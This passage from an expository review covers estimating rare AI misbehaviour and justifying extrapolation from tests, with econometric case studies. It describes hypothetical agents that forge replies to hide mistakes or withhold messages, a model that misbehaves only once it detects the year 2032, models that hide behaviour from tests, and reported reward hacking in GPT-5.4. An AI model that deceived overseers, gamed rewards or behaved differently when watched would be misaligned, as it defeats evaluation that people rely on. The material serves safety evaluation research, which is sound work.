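Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering the original towards harmful answers. Steering can put a network in states it would not otherwise reach, but the weights given to the responses correct for this, because a response the original model would almost never write counts for almost nothing. Their estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

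Sampling a single response per query is a weak test for rare harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response.

Importance sampling can fail without warning if the behaviour has more than one cause. Suppose the email agent forges a reply once in 100,000 runs, half the time because of a deadline and half the time to hide an earlier mistake. A steered version forges because of deadlines in 20% of runs, but to hide a mistake only once in a million runs. In almost every test of 500 steered runs, researchers would see about 100 forgeries, all caused by deadlines, and would estimate a rate of about one in 200,000, half the true rate. About one test in 2,000 would include a forgery meant to hide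 a mistake, and its estimate would be about 1%, a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates bring the method's average estimate up to the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and warn that the weights researchers observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Their method trains the altered model by adjusting its parameters, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repetition, even with training included. In GPT-2, with 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates for a typical event this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

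For most of these events, the researchers chose the appearance of a certain word somewhere in the response, because they could calculate its true probability. The training also needs a signal that tends to rise with the event. If the signal misses one route to the event, the penalty can't restore that route. The method is therefore easier to apply to a known word than to a failure nobody has described.

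Liu and colleagues generate many responses in parallel, using the original model rather than an altered one. They pause at intervals and sort the unfinished responses into groups according to the model's activations and, later, a score for the behaviour. They copy responses from small groups, drop some from large ones, and adjust the responses' statistical weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

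For a small model that writes children's stories, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 0.0000124. The average of 40 estimates from the best version of the method was within 1% of this. However, single estimates varied by more than the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as simply running the model repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues' method showed its main strength when the researchers widened the definition of toxicity after generating the responses, which made the event more than six times as likely. Two methods that had concentrated on the original event, including Angell and colleagues', underestimated the new probability by about 60%. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method were off by 1% to 2%.

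Other methods search over prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations of them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach the worst one in 10,000. The method needs only a model's responses, so the researchers could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure how often prompts cause extremely long answers. An estimate can take as few as 200 responses. But the prompts are strings of words chosen by a mathematical rule, and the estimates change with the rule. Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

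### What an explanation adds to a forecast

These frequencies don't explain why the behaviour occurs, so a company can't use a forecast alone to predict what will happen if it changes the agent's instructions. A perturbation might help it do so. Suppose the sentence about finishing on time multiplies the odds of a forgery by 2.6 on every message. The forecast of 2% for the top 1-in-100,000 message should then rise to about 5%. If the sentence affects only ordinary messages, the forecast should stay at 2%. If the sentence multiplies the odds by 20 on the most dangerous messages, the forecast should rise to about 30%.

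An average effect over the whole test can't distinguish these cases, but the company can rerun the ten highest-scoring messages with and without the sentence and check whether they have a common cause. If removing the deadline lowers the scores of seven messages, and the scores of the other three depend only on a notice that another system will replace the agent, the line has been fitted to two different tails. The rarer one might rise faster and dominate in a larger deployment. The company can't detect this from the fit, which uses only the scores.

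Explanations could also allow estimates of probabilities too small to measure by sampling. In an example from Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this could estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, using about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸. If the conditions were not independent and one cause produced all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Perturbing the conditions one at a time on ordinary inputs would not show whether a rare input triggers all of them.

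Researchers at the same organisation have made this kind of calculation work for simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. In some cases their method was over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks had random weights, so the results don't cover the mechanisms that a language model learns in training.

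Ordinary inputs may never activate some of those mechanisms. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that methods which learn a network's features from typical data may miss features that matter in rare cases. For instance, a feature for lethality might be almost useless for describing everyday behaviour but essential for predicting a catastrophe.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the model never mistakes the year, every query before then has an elicitation probability of zero for the bad behaviour, so the forecast would be zero however many queries were used. Changing the date in a prompt could expose the behaviour in a single run, but only if somebody thought to try it and the model treated the date as real.

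A model that deliberately hides its behaviour may be easier to catch than this suggests. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would occasionally mistake a test for the real opportunity, so its probability of acting badly would be tiny but higher than a harmless model's. Researchers would then only need to detect that difference, not measure the probability accurately. When the organisation made this argument, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

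## What can justify an extrapolation: assumptions, bounds and distant tests

A model that misbehaves only when it detects that the year is 2032 will pass any test in which the year is earlier. Shuo Liu proves in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (2026) that every safety certificate based on behaviour alone has a similar weakness, because it needs a bridge assumption, an untested premise that connects behaviour in tests to behaviour outside them. Developers can state the assumption, work out how much they could conclude without it, or check it with a test far from the data used to build their explanation.

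### Two agents that no test can tell apart

Liu considers an auditor who runs a fixed set of tests and reads the transcripts to certify that an agent's risk in deployment is below some limit. Deployment may include a set of situations, B, that the tests never reach. A second agent could then behave exactly like a safe agent outside B but fail in B. The two agents would produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, so any rule that certifies the safe agent would also certify the unsafe one. For the email agent, B could be reports of dangerous faults in an office that has never shared its email.

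The problem is milder if the tests reach B occasionally. When every test misses B, the two agents' transcripts are indistinguishable. An auditor's chance of flagging the unsafe agent therefore exceeds the chance of flagging the safe one by at most the probability that some test reaches B. If one message in 20,000 reports a dangerous fault, an auditor who wants to flag the unsafe agent 90% of the time and the safe one only 10% of the time needs at least 32,000 messages. Liu shows more generally that the number of test episodes must grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the probability that one episode reaches B.

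The proof has three premises: the auditor sees only transcripts, deployment includes situations outside the tests, and the agent could behave in any way in those situations. The last premise makes this a worst-case result, like the impossibility theorem for feature attributions. Training may rarely produce an agent that handles every ordinary message properly and fails only on fault reports. Relying on this is a bridge assumption about training, and the transcripts contain no evidence for it.

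### Widening the tests and inspecting the model

The most direct remedy is to bring B into the tests. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) does this for agents that need permission to act. In one example, an agent receives a request to stream a camera's video to someone, and the resident has consented. If the resident consents in every test case, an agent that checks for consent and one that ignores it will get the same results. The researchers therefore add a case with the same request, camera and recipient but without consent. The method works only for conditions that somebody has thought to write down, and the researchers rely on a list checked by hand.

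Inspecting a model's internals could relax the assumption that the auditor sees only transcripts. Two agents that write identical text may still have different weights, and the auditor can examine those weights even when they cannot stage the situation of interest. Inspection might also narrow the range of possible behaviour outside the tests, as Santos-Grueiro's limit does for agents whose internal states carry little information about whether they are in a test.

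Most current methods fall short of this because they examine activations only on inputs that researchers already have. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) proposes that, by 2028, a developer's safety submission under European Union law could include the results of a 72-hour audit of the model's internals. The audit would report the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, and the size of the effect of removing part of the network's activity. These measurements would make it harder for an unsafe model to pass, because it would have to resemble a safe one internally as well as in its output. But the audit could still miss a mechanism that its inputs don't activate, so it also needs a bridge assumption.

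### Stating what is supposed to stay the same

Economists expect anyone who makes a causal claim to state its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data would establish the claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask the same of researchers who study the internal workings of models. They say a paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy behind it and list the assumptions. It should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

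For activation patching, they list three assumptions. The patched components must include every causal route to the behaviour, the patch must not activate a route that is normally dormant, and the measured output must reflect the behaviour of interest. The second assumption fails in the small circuit that Grant and colleagues built, where the patch produced the expected answer through a unit that no natural input activates.

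Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers often present a successful check as if it established the cause. They cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who patched the direction that seemed to carry a feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same part of the activation space had the same effect, so the first result, though accurate, did not show that the model used the first direction.

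To show that the problem is common, Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately and do not offer them as an estimate for the whole field. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were very unlikely to reveal one. The coders also agreed only weakly about how much each paper disclosed. Lin and Liu's argument depends mostly on logic and would still hold if the audits had found more disclosure.

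Disclosing these assumptions makes clear what a study has established about the inputs it used. Extrapolating to new inputs requires a further assumption about what stays the same. For the email agent, we might assume that the sentence about finishing on time multiplies the odds of withholding a message by 2.6 in any office where the agent treats its inbox as real. This assumption specifies a scale (odds), a range of contexts (offices) and a regime (the agent treats its inbox as real). It also predicts a definite rate at the second company, so one experiment there could refute it, whereas almost any result would fit the vaguer claim that the sentence makes the agent more secretive.

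Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend testing which parts of an explanation stay the same rather than assuming it. They want researchers to propose what a component does, then derive where its effects should appear, which quantities should change and which should not. They cite evidence that the overall algorithm behind a behaviour can stay fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. An explanation that refers to particular components may therefore fail in a new model even if a more abstract one survives. They also note that when researchers disable an attention head, later components partly compensate, and the amount varies between inputs, so the measured effect varies too, even if the head always does the same job.

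### Bounds on the people nobody observed

Researchers who doubt every available assumption can still calculate the range of answers that the data allow. The mosquito-net experiment leaves out the 12% of people who buy a net at every subsidy and the 22% who never buy one. The average effect of nets on the whole population combines the effects on these two groups with the effect on the 66% who buy a net only at some subsidies.

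The 66% contribute a known amount, −0.181, to the average effect. The population's malaria rate is 38.96% at the smallest subsidy and 20.90% at the largest. Only the 66% changed whether they bought a net, so their nets account for the whole drop of 18.1 percentage points.

Among the most willing 12% of the population, who always have nets, 33.2% catch malaria. Without nets, their malaria rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect of a net on them is between −66.8 points (33.2 − 100) and +33.2 points (33.2 − 0). Weighted by their share of the population, they contribute between −0.080 and +0.040 to the average effect.

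Among the most reluctant 22%, who never have nets, 16.0% catch malaria. With nets, their rate could again be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect is between −16.0 and +84.0 points, and the contribution is between −0.035 and +0.185. The lowest contributions add up to −0.296, and the highest to +0.044.

| Assumption | Most willing 12% | Middle 66% | Most reluctant 22% | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
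| None about the unseen groups | −0.080 to +0.040 | −0.181 | −0.035 to +0.185 | −0.30 to +0.04 |
| Nets never cause harm | −0.080 to 0 | −0.181 | −0.035 to 0 | −0.30 to −0.18 |
| Also, willing people benefit at least as much as more reluctant ones | −0.080 to −0.048 | −0.181 | −0.035 to 0 | −0.30 to −0.23 |

The first range is 0.34 wide, the combined share of the two unseen groups. A larger experiment with the same subsidies would not narrow it. Assuming that nets never cause malaria removes the positive values and cuts the width by about two thirds. The last row adds the assumption that the most willing people benefit at least as much as the next group, whose risk falls by 40 points. The most willing people then lower the average risk by at least 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.048. The true average effect, −0.27, is inside all three ranges.

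A government learns less from this exercise about the reluctant 22%. Without assumptions, a net could lower their risk by as much as 16 points or raise it by as much as 84. If nets never cause harm, the effect is somewhere between a 16-point reduction and zero. The true figure is a 12-point reduction, but the experiment can't rule out that nets would have no effect on these people's risk.

### Trading assumptions for narrower bounds

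Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky (2016), in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference about Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They consider every pattern of effects across levels of reluctance that would reproduce the estimates from the data, and find the smallest and largest answers those patterns allow. Because the answer and the estimates are both weighted averages of the same unknown effects, a computer can find these bounds quickly with linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints.

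Mogstad and Torgovitsky used the method to bound the average effect of nets on people who buy them, which is −0.37 in their example. They started with two summary estimates from the data and varied their assumptions about the curves relating malaria risk to reluctance, with and without a net.

| Assumption about the curves | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | +0.15 |
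| Ninth-degree polynomials | −0.54 | +0.05 |
| Fourth-degree polynomials | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Ninth-degree polynomials that never rise | −0.47 | −0.16 |
| The same, with two more estimates from the data | −0.41 | −0.28 |

Assuming that malaria risk never rises with reluctance to buy a net narrows the range more than replacing ninth-degree polynomials with fourth-degree ones. It is also easier to defend, because people who know they are prone to malaria have more reason to buy a net, while there is no similar reason to choose a particular degree of polynomial. The last row shows that using more of the data can help as much as adding assumptions. Mogstad and Torgovitsky conclude that there is "no free lunch", because with the same data and assumptions, a more distant extrapolation must have a wider range.

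If no pattern of effects both satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the estimates, the method also shows that at least one assumption is wrong. Finding such a pattern does not prove the assumptions true, because a pattern that fits the observed groups may still be wrong about the others.

Researchers can calculate similar bounds for AI agents, but they are often of little use for rare failures. If at most one message in 20,000 reports a dangerous fault, forged replies to these reports can add at most 0.005 percentage points to the email agent's overall forgery rate, but the forgery rate among the fault reports themselves could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

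The success rate of a long task depends on how failures at its stages overlap, as well as on how often each stage fails. Suppose a task has ten stages and each succeeds in 90% of runs. If failures are independent, the whole task succeeds in about 35% of runs. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero, if a different stage fails in each tenth of the runs, to 90%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that the assumption-free lower bound for agents is often exactly zero. The paper therefore defines a certificate as a lower bound together with its assumptions and scope. The scope covers the mix of tasks, the model versions and the way the system's parts are connected, so the developer needs a new certificate after a model upgrade.

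### Certifying a neighbourhood for an explanation

A bound can also apply to distance rather than unseen groups. A certified neighbourhood is a region around an input within which an explanation's accuracy is guaranteed. The reliability score for gradients and the modesty statistic for policy changes can indicate that an extrapolation may have gone too far, but they don't guarantee a safe distance.

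A limit on curvature can give such a guarantee. For the one-feature models f and g, the limit means that a straight-line prediction within 0.1 of the input is wrong by at most 0.02. Such a limit is hard to find for a real network, because the curvature may be higher between the points that researchers check than at any of them.

Sampling requires no such limit. Researchers choose a region, draw random inputs from it and check whether the explanation predicts the model's output on each. If it predicts the output correctly for 300 inputs out of 300, they can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of the region, because an explanation that failed on 1% would pass all 300 checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). They can then try a larger region. Each extra region adds another chance that a faulty explanation passes, so researchers who plan to try five regions need about 460 inputs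 for each to keep the same overall confidence.

Sampling can bound the proportion of inputs on which an explanation fails, but it can't show that the explanation holds for every input. The bound also depends on how researchers draw the inputs. Random edits to an email rarely produce a realistic message, so an explanation could be right on 99% of the edited emails and wrong on most real messages in the region. For an agent, testing each input also takes many runs.

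The company could define a region that matters in practice, such as real messages about deadlines between a week and a year away. The certificate would then cover next month's messages of that type if they came from the same source. It would not cover a message about a deadline one hour away, or a fault report.

### Predicting a subsidy that nobody had received

A held-out test compares a prediction with data that the researchers did not use to make it. If those data come from the same setting, the test shows little about extrapolation, so the most useful held-out tests use data from a distant setting. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) based such a test on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that pays poor families whose children attend school regularly. A randomised trial assigned 320 rural villages to the programme and 186 to a control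 group. The cash payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of a family's income.

Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted the model to data from families in the control villages, and to data collected from families in the treated villages before the programme began. None of these families had yet received the subsidy, so the data could not directly show how parents respond to one.

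The data did show how parents respond to children's wages. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn, so a subsidy makes school more attractive, much as a lower wage does. The bridge assumption is that a peso of subsidy affects the decision as much as a peso of a child's earnings. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that they could not let the two effects differ without data from after the programme began.

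They then predicted attendance in the treated villages in 1998, after payments had started. For children aged 12 to 15, predicted and actual attendance differed by 0.5 percentage points for girls and 0.8 for boys. This accuracy is impressive, but most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy, so a model could come fairly close without capturing its effect.

Predicting the subsidy's effect is a harder test. For girls, one version of the prediction was a rise of 10.1 points, and the trial estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. Predictions from the control villages were slightly below that range. For boys, the model predicted about as large an effect as for girls, but the trial estimates were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model did worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school,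 overestimating attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. The trial estimates for this small group are imprecise, so some of that error may be chance.

The test was distant only in that the subsidy was new; the villages, families and period were the same. Todd and Wolpin also predicted that children would complete about half a year more of schooling if the programme had existed throughout their parents' marriage. The trial was too short to check this. Its support for the one-year predictions gives some reason to trust the longer-term one, but less than a direct test would.

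### Which kinds of model transfer

Todd and Wolpin tested one model on one new policy. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared four models across many settings. They collected 44 datasets in which people stated how much money they considered as good as a lottery ticket, such as one with a 50% chance of $10. Two of the models were economic theories, and the other two were flexible machine-learning methods with no built-in theory of how people choose.

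When each method was fitted and tested on the same group of people, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The better theory, cumulative prospect theory, had an average error only 6% larger than that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the target group itself. A value of 1 means that the transferred method predicted as well as the best method fitted to the target group. The middle 90% of values ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two ranges start at the same value, but the random forest did much worse in its hardest transfers. A comparison within one group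 would still have favoured the random forest.

Thirty of the datasets came from a single study that offered almost the same lotteries in 30 countries. All the methods transferred about equally well among these datasets, even though the people differed. The flexible methods failed when the lotteries changed, so their flexibility alone does not explain the failure.

An example from the paper shows why. Suppose expected utility theory and a decision tree are both fitted exactly to one observation, that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A new lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree predicts $3 because it was fitted to only that value. Expected utility theory predicts about $10.90 because it relates the values of different lotteries. If the test instead used the original lottery with a new group of people who valued it at $4, both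 methods would predict $3 and be equally wrong.

For AI agents, new inputs correspond to new lotteries, and a new model version corresponds to a new group of people. An explanation that correctly describes how the agent weighs deadlines might help predict its behaviour with deadlines outside the test range, but it would have no such advantage if an update changed how the agent weighs them. The result also depends on the theory being roughly right, since errors in the theory would carry over into the extrapolation.

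### Scoring predictions about AI models

Researchers can run the same kind of test on agents. They would measure the effects of small changes, write down what their explanation predicts for a large change, and only then make it. They should also write down a simple baseline prediction, such as no further change in behaviour, because an explanation that predicts no better than the baseline adds nothing to the forecast.

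For example, researchers who have measured the effect of one deadline sentence on the email agent's rate of withholding could predict the rate with five such sentences. Adding the same number of percentage points for each extra sentence gives 17%, and multiplying the odds by the same factor each time gives 70%. The baseline assumes the extra sentences have no effect and gives 5%. If the measured rate is 31%, the additive rule is off by 14 points and the baseline by 26. The multiplicative rule is off by 39 points, so it would be less accurate than the baseline.

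Writing the predictions down first prevents researchers from choosing the scale afterwards. It also commits them to one account of the regime. Without that commitment, they could explain any surprise by supposing that the agent had recognised a test.

OpenAI used a design of this kind to predict how GPT-5.4 would behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new responses and used these rates as forecasts. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the corresponding data from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

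Across three releases, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that could come from some kinds of misbehaviour always being far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories than a baseline that assumed no change since the previous model, but its average score was no better. The data therefore did not support the preregistered hypothesis that the simulation would outperform the baseline.

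The simulation did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline in 8 of them. This is encouraging, because forecasts matter most when something changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and a baseline that predicts no change is bound to look worse in categories chosen because their rates changed.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved, rather than changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the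 largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The results from Williams and colleagues show why the baseline is essential, but not whether small perturbations predict large ones, because they changed the model and kept the conversations realistic. A similar study of perturbations would need many predictions from small changes, each paired with the measured result of a large change in the same environment. Andrews and colleagues point out that their statistical method extends to such pairs, even though a large change is not a random draw from the small ones.

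Past errors can provide a limit for the next one without a theory of how the agent works. Suppose researchers have one error from each of 19 pairs and are about to make a prediction for a twentieth. If the twentieth pair is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It has only a 5% chance of being the largest, so the worst error so far is an upper limit with 95% confidence.

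It does require the next case to resemble the earlier ones, which is another bridge assumption. Andrews and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if researchers choose where to run experiments in a way that is related to the results. The email company can collect its 19 pairs only in offices that allow testing, and only on messages it can write or obtain. An office that keeps its fault reports confidential is missing from the record, and its reason for keeping them confidential may also affect how the agent behaves there.
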